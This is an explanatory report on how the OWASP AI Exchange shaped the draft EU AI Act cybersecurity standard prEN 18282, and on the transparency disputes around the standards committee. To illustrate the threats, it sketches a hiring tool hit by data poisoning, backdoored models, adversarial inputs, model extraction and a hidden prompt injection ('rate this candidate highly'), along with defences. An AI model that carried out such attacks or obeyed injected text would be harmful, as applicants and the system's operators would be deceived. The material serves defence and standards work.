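# The OWASP AI Exchange and the European cybersecurity standard for the AI Act

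## The AI Act's cybersecurity rule, the draft standard and the OWASP AI Exchange

The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online guide to attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that software developers know mainly for its Top 10 list of security risks in web applications. According to its home page, the AI Exchange has shaped the draft security standard for the European Union's AI Act, prEN 18282, "Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems". Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are preparing the standard to help companies comply with Article 15(5) of the Act.

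### What Article 15(5) requires

Many of the duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, concern high-risk AI systems. These are systems for uses that the Act lists, such as sorting job applications, and systems in certain products that EU safety law already regulates. The provider is responsible for the system's design. A provider is a person or organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A company that only uses the system in its business is a deployer and has different duties.

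Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its fifth paragraph contains the cybersecurity rule. High-risk systems must withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance", as worded on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The paragraph also lists five things a provider may need to defend against. A hiring tool that scores CVs can illustrate all five.

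- Data poisoning is the manipulation of the data from which a model learns. Someone slips a few thousand invented records into the employer's file of past hires, all of them successful candidates from one college, and the tool learns to favour that college.
- Model poisoning is the manipulation of a pre-trained component, a ready-made model on which the provider builds. The provider downloads a free language model to read the CVs, and whoever uploaded it has altered it to give top marks to any CV that contains a certain odd phrase.
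- An adversarial example, which the Act pairs with "model evasion", is an input that someone has designed to make the model err. An applicant discovers that swapping a handful of words for synonyms moves a CV from the bottom of the ranking to the top.
- A confidentiality attack extracts information that the system should not give away. A rival firm submits thousands of slightly different CVs, compares the scores, and learns enough to build a copy of the tool.
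- A model flaw is a weakness in the model itself that an outsider can exploit. The tool happens to treat every CV without dates as proof of long experience, and word gets round.

Four of the five items on the list are attacks, while the fifth, model flaws, is something an attacker finds. Article 15 does not explain "confidentiality attacks" or "model flaws". In the May 2026 text of the draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), CEN and CENELEC extend the definition of data poisoning beyond training data to the data that a system uses or looks up while it is running. They adapted this definition from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, the international standard on AI security, which OWASP says the Exchange also shaped.

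The Act pairs adversarial examples with model evasion, but the draft defines them separately. An adversarial example involves a small change to an expected input, while model evasion is the wider term for any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. Confidentiality attacks include membership inference (finding out whether someone's record was in the training data), model inversion (reconstructing that data from the system's outputs) and model extraction (copying the model). The draft also defines prompt injection, which Article 15(5) does not mention. In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the system. In an indirect one, the attacker hides them in material the system will read later, as when an applicant writes "rate this candidate highly" in white letters on a white page.

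Article 15(5) also lists measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. In the example of the invented hiring records, the provider might prevent such an attack by restricting who can add to the training data, and detect one by looking for sudden clusters of near-identical records. It would respond by withdrawing the affected version, then resolve the problem by deleting the false records and retraining the model.

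"Control" is the least obvious of the five. Security specialists usually use it to mean any countermeasure, as OWASP does in the Exchange. CEN and CENELEC define it more narrowly in the draft, as a measure to limit, contain or manage the consequences of an attack over time. For the hiring tool, that could be a person who checks every automatic rejection.

The Act does not require any particular technique. It calls for these measures "where appropriate", and for solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". This wording does not specify how much testing is enough or how many poisoned records a model should withstand.

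### Who turns the rule into a standard

EU lawmakers leave that kind of detail out on purpose. Since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, they have limited such laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. The European Commission described this arrangement in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission values standards because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and other groups. A standard that it requests to support a law is called a harmonised standard. If the Commission approves the finished standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

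The Commission therefore acts at the beginning, when it issues a standardisation request that specifies the legal requirements the standard must address, and at the end, when it judges whether the result reflects the law. At the time of its reply, it also had seven officials on the AI standards committee as observers and counsellors. They attend meetings and explain the Act to the experts, but they do not draft or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials also reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act and found problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements.

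CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and two of the three standards bodies that the EU recognises for this work. The third is ETSI, which grew out of telecommunications. The members of CEN and CENELEC are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries, including some outside the EU such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. In June 2021 the two organisations set up a joint technical committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 21, with the Danish standards body as its secretariat. JTC 21's chair, Hallensleben (2025), wrote in *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context* that the committee had about 200 experts from some 25 countries, with more than a thousand others working at national level.

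JTC 21 divides its work among five working groups. Working Group 5 (WG 5) handles cybersecurity and drafts prEN 18282 with ETSI, ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) and JTC 13 (CEN and CENELEC's general cybersecurity committee). The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that individual experts apply through their national standards bodies. Outside organisations, including OWASP, can take part as liaisons, which may contribute but do not vote.

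Very little of this work happens in public. Under the rules of CEN and CENELEC, working documents should stay within the participating bodies, and experts may not normally disclose who else attended a meeting or who those people work for. Even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed an expert. Outsiders therefore cannot trace through successive drafts who proposed which sentence, and the main source on OWASP's part in the work is OWASP itself.

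Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, brought the complaint that led to the Ombudsman's inquiry. It argued that a few large companies dominate the standards work and that the experts' affiliations should be public. The Commission answered that, according to a 2025 questionnaire, more than half of JTC 21's experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or academia, though it held no official statistics of its own. It also said that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, favoured more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

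### The two requests, and what prEN 18282 leaves out

The European Commission has issued its request for AI standards twice. It sent the first, C(2023)3215, on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman, before the EU had adopted the Act. The second, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), C(2025) 3871, repealed the first and tied the work to the Act as adopted.

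*Cybersecurity for AI Systems*, from StandICT.eu, an initiative that supports European standards experts, reproduces the Commission's earlier wording on cybersecurity, which was considerably different. The Commission then wanted two kinds of measures, to "prevent and control" attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples, whereas Article 15(5) now lists five. The earlier wording also covered weaknesses in the underlying computer infrastructure, which CEN and CENELEC have since excluded from the draft standard. Ordinary IT security still applies to AI systems, but providers have to look for it in other standards.

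The draft also leaves out accuracy and robustness, although Article 15 covers them together with cybersecurity. In the introduction, CEN and CENELEC name only Article 15(5) as the provision that prEN 18282 supports, and the Commission lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as three separate items among the ten subjects it requested. The robustness rule, in Article 15(4), concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, which can occur without an attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar distinction between adversarial and non-adversarial causes of unintended changes in a model's output. For example, a car may misread a road sign because fog hides it from the camera, which is a robustness problem, or because someone has put a sticker on the sign to fool the camera, which is a cybersecurity problem.

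JTC 21's Working Group 4 covers accuracy and robustness in a series of standards on AI trustworthiness, and the numbering of that series has changed. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project record that the German standards body DIN dates to May 2025, lists the two subjects together as prEN 18229-2, and other pages still repeat that number. By July 2026 that number belonged to transparency, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité. DIN now lists accuracy as Part 4 (EN 18229-4) and robustness as Part 5 (EN 18229-5), in separate projects that both date from 4 August 2026.

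### The OWASP AI Exchange

The Exchange began in late 2022 as OWASP's AI security and privacy guide. Rob van der Veer of Software Improvement Group, a Dutch consultancy, founded and leads the Exchange, and he also holds posts in the standards work. By OWASP's count, the guide now has 383 pages and 83 contributors from 25 countries. Some contributors supplied substantial material on adversarial machine learning, while others corrected formatting. OWASP credits 17 of the 83 with reviewing the AI Act standard in summer 2026.

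Anyone can propose a change to the Exchange. Each page has an edit link, and the source files are on the code-sharing site GitHub. Contributors can also raise an issue there, send a suggestion to the leadership team, or apply to join the authors, who have a closed discussion channel. OWASP asks contributors not to promote commercial products, to disclose any link to tools or articles they cite, and to label work produced with material help from AI. It wants the text to be clear to readers who don't specialize in AI security. The Exchange is separate from OWASP's GenAI Security Project, which publishes the Top 10 list of risks for applications built on large language models.

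The OWASP guide sorts threats into three groups by where and when the attacker gets in. Input threats reach a system in use through its inputs, and include adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks that rely on many queries. Development-time threats target the environment where the system is built, or its supply chain, and include the poisoning of training data or of a downloaded model. Runtime conventional threats are other attacks on a system in operation, such as breaking into the server that holds the model. Article 15(5) groups attacks by type instead, so a provider who wants to use the guide for the Act has to match the two classifications. The guide is also broader in places, with sections on privacy and on general controls for a whole organisation.

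OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* describes the position of the project's leaders as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". They want the guide to contribute to the AI Act, ISO/IEC 27090 and OWASP's own Top 10 lists, and their roadmap includes getting version 1.0 into at least the AI Act and ISO/IEC 27090. These are intentions, and a committee may ignore what an outside group sends it.

OWASP releases the Exchange under CC0, a public-domain dedication that lets anyone use any part without attribution, though the charter includes a request for credit where possible. CEN and CENELEC, by contrast, take over the exploitation rights in what experts contribute, and their members sell the finished standards. Members of WG 5 could copy a paragraph of the Exchange word for word into prEN 18282 without having to credit OWASP, so a missing credit in the draft would not show that the text came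 from elsewhere.

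## How OWASP's text and people entered the drafting group

Van der Veer represented the Netherlands in WG 5 before OWASP had any formal place there, and he brought in material from the Exchange. Van der Veer (2024) wrote in *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, an email of 29 May to OWASP's board, that he had been "channeling OWASP content" from the project, for which he had assembled 35 experts. He does not say when he joined the working group or which passages he brought to it.

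A national expert needs no special permission to do this. *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation of JTC 21, reports that experts in working groups represent themselves and their companies, not their countries. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told the investigators that a group often starts with no text and asks its members for material. Shrishak said that people who arrive with their own policy "can set the frame". The remark was about large companies that submit their internal policies, but a finished guide to AI security gives its authors the same advantage. According to van der Veer, CEN and CENELEC needed outside help with a difficult subject, and the Exchange already had a catalogue of threats and controls to offer.

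### The liaison agreement

It bothered van der Veer that OWASP's involvement depended entirely on him, and that some participants were asking what OWASP was and did not always take it seriously. OWASP is not an official standards body. In January 2024 it applied to become a liaison organisation. He wrote that the member countries voted on the application and that it passed after six weeks. OWASP had signed the agreement by late May, but in early July he was still waiting for CEN and CENELEC to confirm they had the signature.

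CEN-CENELEC's Guide 25, *The concept of Cooperation with European Organizations and other stakeholders* (2021), sets the conditions for a liaison. For a joint committee such as JTC 21, both the committee and the relevant technical boards must approve it. The applicant must have members from at least four CEN or CENELEC countries and represent a significant part of the European interest in its field. National members must also actively want its help. Eligible applicants include European organisations, international organisations based in Europe, and consortia of European or international undertakings. Van der Veer does not say which category OWASP qualified under.

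He told the board that OWASP would gain access to the working group's documents, the right to contribute and a place at meetings. Guide 25 confirms all three, but a liaison has no vote. Its representatives can only observe in the technical committee, but they take part in a working group as experts. They may propose turning a document into a European standard, but it must then go through the regular consensus and approval process.

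Their submissions must also represent the consensus view of the organisation's members or stakeholders. A trade association can meet that condition by asking its members, but this is harder for an openly edited website with dozens of volunteer contributors. Van der Veer's email does not include a procedure for establishing their consensus.

The fee is small, at about $700 a year for each working group according to Van der Veer. CEN-CENELEC set it at 570 euros for 2022, but for each technical committee, including all its working groups. The difference would matter if OWASP's other projects joined JTC 13's groups on security evaluation and product security, as Van der Veer suggested, because under CEN-CENELEC's rule one extra fee would cover all of those groups. The larger burden is people's time, along with travel and hotels, which experts usually pay for themselves.

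Van der Veer expected the new status to make the Exchange's text count as input from an official liaison rather than something that "Rob and his team have been preparing". He also expected to be able to bring colleagues to meetings or send a substitute. OWASP's board later decided to set up a project to coordinate its dealings with standards bodies, and he asked to stay out of it so that he could concentrate on the content. OWASP still relied on him, and in a later biography for a conference in Vienna it describes him as its official liaison with CEN and CENELEC and as co-editor in WG 5.

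### What a co-editor can decide

Rob van der Veer's profile on the website of his employer, Software Improvement Group, lists "elected co-editor" of prEN 18282 first among his achievements. His speaker profile on Sessionize has the same description. Neither profile includes a date, the name of another editor or any information about who voted.

Van der Veer probably became co-editor in late 2024 or in 2025. OWASP's biography of him for its 2024 conference in San Francisco credits him with 32 years in AI and mentions his work in WG 5, but no editorship. The Vienna biography gives 33 years and includes the co-editor post. He signed *OWASP's role in standardization* (Van der Veer, 2025), a letter of 16 February to the OWASP board, with the name of WG 5 and no title. That might suggest that he was elected after that date, but he left out his titles in other organisations too.

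An editor puts what the working group's experts have agreed into wording and prepares the next version of the draft, but cannot adopt it. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) does not list working groups among the "technical bodies", the committees and similar bodies that mostly work through national delegations. A complete draft goes to public enquiry, then to a formal vote of the members of CEN and CENELEC, and then to ratification. The national bodies can reject a text even if all of WG 5 supports it.

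Within those limits, an editor can still have considerable influence. Whoever writes the first version of a paragraph settles what the others will argue about, and most participants do not write. An officer in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there keep track of the work and at most five write standards. Small choices of wording also have legal weight. "Shall" creates a requirement and "should" only a recommendation, and only requirements help give providers the presumption of conformity.

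A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, shows how much influence an editor with a ready text can have. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard at international level and was also JTC 21's editor for the corresponding European item. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large US technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. Other experts objected that it covers an organisation and its processes, while the Act regulates products. They eventually agreed to go through it line by line, and the Commission found it unsuitable for the Act. The companies did not get their text adopted as it stood, but it set the agenda throughout the dispute, which delayed the work by more than a year.

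### The review in summer 2026

By 2026 there was a complete draft to comment on, and more of the Exchange's contributors became involved. OWASP credits 17 reviewers on its contributors' page. Nine list the United States, five list EU countries (Bulgaria, France, Poland, Portugal and Spain), two list Nigeria and one lists the United Kingdom. Eleven give an employer or university outside OWASP, including OpenAI, the defence contractor L3Harris, the banks BNP Paribas and UBS, and the consultancy Capgemini. OWASP also credits Violeta Klein, from Bulgaria, with leading the review. Another contributor, Lodewijk Bergmans, is not among the 17 but has a credit for "normativity input" on the AI Act. In standards work, normative text is the part that users must follow.

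OWASP does not list the reviewers' comments on that page or say how it submitted them. Anyone could comment through a national standards body during the public enquiry, for which DIN (2026) set 15 July as the German deadline. As a liaison, OWASP could also send technical contributions directly to WG 5. Guide 25 expressly gives partner organisations, which have a higher and more expensive status, the right to comment in a public enquiry, but it does not list that right for liaisons. The American and Nigerian reviewers have no national body in CEN or CENELEC, so the liaison was the obvious channel for them, though another country's body could have taken their comments.

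The credits show who took part and, in most cases, where they work, which is more than outsiders can learn about WG 5 itself. But the credits alone cannot show whether WG 5 changed anything as a result.

### Free text and a priced draft

The Exchange's copyright terms made its text unusually easy for the committee to use. According to the European Commission, experts who hand over their rights to CEN and CENELEC may keep using their own material only as long as this does not harm the exploitation of the common work. If the Exchange's text were under ordinary copyright, someone would have to find out which of its 83 contributors wrote a passage and get their agreement.

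Many open licences would cause a different problem, because some require a credit and others require anything built on the text to be free on the same terms, which would not suit organisations that sell standards. CC0 has none of these restrictions, and van der Veer told OWASP's board that the material was "Free of copyright and attribution".

Text contributed on these terms is hard to trace because no permission letter or licence notice shows where it came from. Outsiders can't see the working documents, so they can only look for wording that the Exchange and the published draft share. Even a close match doesn't establish which text came first, because people who work on the standard also write for the Exchange and may have brought ideas from the standard into it.

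The Exchange is free, but DIN charges at least 149.80 euros for the draft standard, prEN 18282. Comparing the two texts therefore costs money, and even a contributor whose paragraph was used in the draft might have to pay to read it there.

A court ruling may change this for the finished standard. On 5 March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law, in a case brought by Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards once they are cited in the Official Journal, but it does not apply the ruling to drafts or minutes.

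For the minutes, this is the Commission's interpretation, not the Court's ruling. The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, pointed out in a letter of 30 April to the Commission's president that the Court had not taken a position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

### The complaint about JTC 21

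The Ombudsman was writing about Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint, which concerns JTC 21 as a whole, not OWASP. The campaign group had tried to identify the committee's members, mostly by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned it, and found 143. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent. Academia and think tanks had 23 representatives, and civil society had 13. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, but most of those companies had only one person there, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions in a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager.

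These figures are rough. They rest on what people say about themselves online, and the Commission counted more than 200 experts on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to suspect a bias, but consultants looking for clients probably have more reason than civil servants to advertise a committee seat.

The Commission's account has changed. In January 2025 it told the campaign group that industry still made up the majority of participants, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it cited the questionnaire in which independent and non-industry experts were the majority. JTC 21 launched that questionnaire in March 2025, after the campaign group had published its findings, and the results are on an internal platform where outsiders cannot check them. The two surveys may also have classified people differently,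 since a self-employed consultant could count as a consultancy in one and as independent in the other.

Corporate Europe Observatory asked for four things:

- the Commission should publish the affiliations of the experts
- consultants should declare their interests and name the clients they represent
- minutes and working documents should be public
- societal interests should have a more balanced representation

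It used the rules for the European Commission's own expert groups as its model. The Commission objected that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a fair objection to copying all the rules. But publishing affiliations would not exclude anyone, and the Commission's only comment on this was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

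The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cites the standards bodies' code of conduct as a sign of their commitment to transparency, although the code also instructs participants not to reveal who else attended meetings.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the summary of her decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. The announcement of 27 November emphasised that request, so someone who read only the headline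 could mistake the outcome for a defeat for the Commission.

Van der Veer's affiliations are fairly easy to find. His employer, Software Improvement Group, advertises his post in WG 5, and OWASP names his employer. Corporate Europe Observatory does not mention him or OWASP in its investigation. Outsiders cannot see how he keeps his roles apart. When WG 5 discusses a passage from the Exchange, he may be the person who wrote it, submitted it as liaison and has to work it into the draft. His employer also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it works on AI security and sells a software assurance platform. None of this shows that he has favoured OWASP or his company. The other experts in WG 5 can object to his wording, and the national bodies vote on the result, but only people inside the process can judge how well those checks have worked.

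There is a good case for having practitioners like van der Veer in the drafting group. In his 2025 letter, which proposed a publicity campaign, he argued that practitioners keep standards practical and fair, and stop them being "made in an ivory tower". The argument holds without the campaign. WG 5 has to specify defences against attacks that relatively few people have carried out or tried to stop, and the Exchange's contributors include staff of security companies such as Trail of Bits and HiddenLayer and of research institutes such as Fraunhofer. Anyone can also read the Exchange and propose a correction, which makes it easier to inspect than a company's internal policy. Once a passage goes into WG 5, however, its authors can follow what happens to it only if they have access through a national body or OWASP brings them in.

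## What the draft standard requires and how much of it comes from the Exchange

CEN and CENELEC's draft of May 2026 has 55 pages. The first 13 are free and contain the contents list, the introduction, the scope and many of the definitions. The requirements start on page 17, in the part that national standards bodies sell. The contents list shows what a provider has to do and in which order, but readers need the paid text to find out how strict each requirement is.

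### Principles and exclusions

In the introduction, CEN-CENELEC gives four principles for interpreting the draft:

- It applies to high-risk AI systems, and providers of other systems can use it as well.
- It covers security risks that are specific to AI, and does not replace the rules on data governance, human oversight or fundamental rights.
- Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", a provider can take alternative measures and justify them in the technical documentation.
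- Nobody can eliminate every security risk, so providers should aim for protection that is proportionate and in line with the state of the art.

The principle on alternative measures gives providers the most freedom. Suppose the provider of a hiring tool builds it on a language model that another company trained. The provider cannot search the training data for poisoned records because it has never had the data. Instead, the provider could test the finished model for suspicious preferences, retrain it on trusted records, and explain the choice in its documentation.

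Without this principle, CEN and CENELEC would have to leave out techniques that only some providers can use, or require them of everyone. But the provider is the first to judge what is attainable, and it is not clear from the introduction whether cost is a good enough reason. It is also unclear how much weight the principle has, because by the usual drafting rules an introduction cannot contain requirements. A provider who relies on the principle would therefore want to find the same permission in the clauses themselves. According to the scope, the standard will also provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, and the stricter those criteria are, the more often providers will want to use the exception.

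CEN and CENELEC exclude conventional cybersecurity from the draft standard, defining it as any cybersecurity that is not specific to AI. The line is hard to draw in practice. For example, an attacker might steal an employee's password and use it to add invented hires to the training data. The provider needs both conventional security to protect the password and AI-specific security to spot the invented hires. The draft has no normative references (other standards that a user must also apply), so it does not make any particular conventional standard compulsory.

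### A poisoned hiring tool, clause by clause

The rest of the draft follows the order in which a provider would work. The example used here is a provider that retrains its CV-screening tool every month on employers' records of past hires and worries that someone will add fake records. The subjects of the clauses below come from the draft, but the details about the hiring tool are made up for illustration.

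Clause 5 sets out a general framework, and the provider starts with clause 6, which covers the system's circumstances and assets. CEN and CENELEC define circumstances as short-term conditions and the environment as the long-term factors around a system. Annex D, which covers AI-specific assets, is normative, so it is part of the requirements. The provider might list the hiring records and the trained model as assets, and note that 40 employers upload their records directly.

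Clause 7 covers vulnerabilities. The vulnerability here is that nobody checks whether the people in the uploaded records exist. Clause 8 covers threats, such as a recruitment agency that wants its candidates to score well and has a contact at one of the employers. Both clauses include a step for linking threats, vulnerabilities and measures, so the provider should be able to explain which vulnerability each measure addresses.

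Under clause 9, the provider decides which risks are relevant and which it can accept. CEN and CENELEC define a cybersecurity risk by the size and probability of a loss or disruption, and a note to the definition mentions harm to an organisation. In this example, most of the harm would fall on applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects, so a provider that counted only its own losses would underestimate the risk. The draft also contains the AI Act's broader definition of risk, which covers harm of any kind. CEN and CENELEC want providers to consider cybersecurity within their overall risk management for the system.

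Clause 10, on measures, is the longest, at about 12 pages. It has 25 subclauses, one for each pairing of the five items in Article 15(5) with the law's five kinds of measure, from preventing data poisoning to controlling for model flaws. A final subclause, at most a page long, covers threats to generative AI, including large language models, and has no separate headings for the five kinds of measure.

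The provider would turn to subclause 10.1, which has about two pages on data poisoning. The free sample includes only its headings. The following table lists techniques that could go under each heading, taken from the OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats* and, for the response, *2. Input threats*. OWASP does not sort its controls this way, and some would fit under more than one heading.

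| Heading in the draft | Technique in the Exchange | Illustration for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Remove an input field, so the model cannot memorise a poisoned pattern in it | Train the model without the name of the applicant's college |
| Detect | Measure how far each record departs from the usual pattern | Discard the strangest records and have someone check the borderline ones |
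| Respond | Return to an earlier version that is known to be good | Use last month's model while staff investigate |
| Resolve | Retrain the model on clean data until it forgets the poisoned pattern | Retrain on hires that employers have confirmed |
| Control | Run several models trained on different parts of the data | Ignore a model whose scores differ sharply from the others |

Some of these techniques have drawbacks in hiring. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that a filter for unusual records can also remove rare but genuine ones. The provider might discard the records of successful hires with the least typical careers, and the tool would then learn to mark such people down. Careful attackers can also evade the filter by making their records look ordinary. To undo an attack, the guide describes "selective amnesia", which makes a model forget both its task and the poisoned pattern and then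 teaches it the task again. This can work with as little as 0.1 per cent of the original training data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it was about 30 times faster than training from scratch, but CVs vary much more than digits.

Clause 11 covers testing, including a subclause on resistance to poisoning. The provider could add 100 invented hires from one college to a copy of the training data, retrain the model and measure how far that college's applicants rise in the ranking, then repeat the test with 500 and 1,000. The clause also covers acceptance criteria, so the provider should decide beforehand how large a rise is acceptable. Another subclause covers "life cycle triggers", which presumably determine when to test again. For this tool, each monthly retraining would be a sensible trigger.

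Ordinary tests can miss a poisoned model. In the OWASP AI Exchange's example, an attacker teaches a missile's camera system to mistake a house for a fighter plane only if the house has a white cross on its door. A test set of normal houses would not include any with these crosses. The provider of the hiring tool would have the same problem if the invented hires taught the model to reward an odd phrase that no genuine applicant uses.

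Finally, clause 12 covers documenting each earlier step and the instructions for use. The provider would record why it chose its filter and how the model performed in the tests. In the instructions, it might ask employers to confirm that every record they upload belongs to a real employee.

### What OWASP claims to have contributed

In *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls*, slides dated 19 February 2024, van der Veer (2024) made the oldest and strongest claim about the Exchange's contribution, that JTC 21 had "adopted verbatim" content from the Exchange for the AI Act. He did not specify which content or how much. The CEN-CENELEC project record for prEN 18282 gives a start date of 2 October 2024, so he must have been describing an earlier working document. WG 5 has had more than two years since the slides to rewrite or remove that text.

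A year later, van der Veer told OWASP's board that the project had contributed its "security framework" to both ISO/IEC 27090 and the AI Act standard. He said WG 5 had approved the European text, which had gone to the European Commission and the EU countries for consultation on 7 February 2025. This is more specific than the slides because it refers to an approved text. But the public enquiry didn't begin for another 15 months, and in the meantime the Commission's reviewers found problems with the AI Act drafts.

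SANS (2025), a cybersecurity training organisation that had just partnered with OWASP, said in a July 2025 press release that the Exchange's content "feeds straight into" the standards. The Exchange's current home page makes the milder claim that the guide "shaped" the draft. That word could be accurate whether the Exchange contributed a few influential definitions or most of clause 10.

OWASP also says how many pages it contributed to the AI Act standard. It claimed 50 in an earlier edition of the OWASP AI Exchange's guide and claims 70 in the current *0. AI Security Overview*. The whole draft is only 55 pages long, including a contents list, definitions copied from the AI Act and several annexes. A page of a contribution may hold less text than a page of a standard, but the figure can only sensibly refer to what OWASP submitted, not what WG 5 kept.

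OWASP also says it contributed 70 pages to the international standard. This claim has the same problem, because the April 2025 draft, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity* (2025), had 46 pages.

### Where the two texts match

The outline of clause 10 comes from the list in Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which the draft's scope repeats almost word for word. Any group of drafters could have turned that list into the same 25 subclauses. The headings do not use OWASP's arrangement by where and when an attacker gets in. The draft also has a whole clause on vulnerabilities, which have no separate chapter in the Exchange. If WG 5 used a lot of OWASP's material, it broke it up and put it into a different structure.

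The draft's headings match the Exchange most closely in Annex B, on recommended organisational controls. Its three parts cover an AI management system, good software engineering in AI development, and the inclusion of AI in information security management. In his 2024 slides, van der Veer grouped the Exchange's governance controls in much the same way, under AI risk management, AI software engineering and information security management. But international standards also cover all three subjects, and WG 5 could have drawn on them directly. Van der Veer led the writing of one of them, ISO/IEC 5338, on the life cycle of AI systems. The annex is also only informative, so a provider can ignore it and still meet the standard.

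The evidence from prompt injection is weaker. The slides list direct and indirect injection as separate threats, and the draft defines each. Security researchers had drawn this distinction since 2023, so WG 5 did not need OWASP for it. The defences are harder to compare. In 2024 the Exchange already included checking prompts, keeping untrusted input apart from instructions and limiting how often users can query a model. Query limits slow attackers who need many attempts to find a prompt that works. OWASP AI Exchange now calculates that an attack needing 10,000 queries would take about a week at one query a minute. Much of its newer advice is about AI agents, such as limits on how many actions an agent can take in a session. The draft has no heading on agents, and its short subclause on generative AI has little room for this material.

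The draft standard and the OWASP AI Exchange both use the unusual term "exposure-restricted data". CEN and CENELEC define it as data that pose an unacceptable risk when unauthorised people see them, and the Exchange uses it in its advice on query limits. Most security specialists would write "confidential" or "sensitive" data, so the two groups probably did not choose the term independently.

The term could have originated in either the Exchange or the draft, though. The Exchange's roadmap includes a project led by van der Veer, called "EU AI Act Flow Back", to put the research for the standard into the guide. OWASP also credits one contributor with extensive editing to transfer research on controls. In May 2024, the guide's advice on checking training data was a few short paragraphs. The current version has separate parts on the control's aim, use and limits, and discusses when the deployer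 is better placed than the provider to apply it. The distinction between providers and deployers is central to the AI Act. Parts of today's Exchange may therefore resemble the draft because OWASP wrote them for the draft first, or because its contributors learned from the other experts in WG 5.

The source notes in the draft do not show how much of it comes from the Exchange. The free pages include 24 definitions that do not come from EU law. Seven of them credit an ISO/IEC standard and none credits OWASP. The other 17, including those of prompt injection and exposure-restricted data, list no source. The Exchange's licence allows copying without credit, so WG 5 could have taken any of these 17 from it, but its members could equally have written them themselves. The bibliography, on the last page of the paid text, would show whether the committee cites the Exchange anywhere.

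### The route through ISO/IEC 27090

The wording on data poisoning can be traced further back. In May 2024, an older version of the OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats* described an attacker who manipulates "(training) data to affect the algorithm's behavior", and noted that such attacks are also called "causative attacks". The ISO/IEC draft of April 2025 referred to "data that the model uses to train to affect the AI system's behaviour". CEN and CENELEC cite that definition in prEN 18282, correct its grammar, and give "causative attack" as an alternative name.

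The Exchange's text is the earliest of these three, and the texts are similar enough that a connection is plausible. But researchers had been writing about causative attacks on machine learning since the 2000s, and the committee for ISO/IEC 27090 had been working since 2022, the year the Exchange began. All three groups may have used the same older literature. OWASP's references on data poisoning include publications by ETSI and ENISA, which both help WG 5 with the European standard.

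The idea that poisoning can also affect documents a system looks up while running may have reached the draft the same way. CEN and CENELEC list their changes to the ISO/IEC definition, and this extension is not among them, so it was probably already in the international draft. In May 2024, the OWASP AI Exchange was advising readers to protect such documents as they would training data, because both determine how the model behaves. But CEN and CENELEC also added material of their own, including a note to the definition that quotes ISO/IEC 19761, a standard for measuring the size of software that has no obvious connection to OWASP.

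The international standard, ISO/IEC 27090, was published on 14 October 2026 as *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026). It gives guidance, whereas the European draft contains requirements. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent summary, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page of advice on each. They include "output injection", in which a model's output carries an attack into another system. The Exchange already had this threat in the 2024 slides, but it is not in Article 15(5) or in the headings of prEN 18282. The standard also has an annex on federated learning, a way of training a model without collecting all the data in one place, and the Exchange had a long section on it by May 2024. Judging by the subjects they cover, the Exchange has more in common with ISO/IEC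 27090 than with the European draft.

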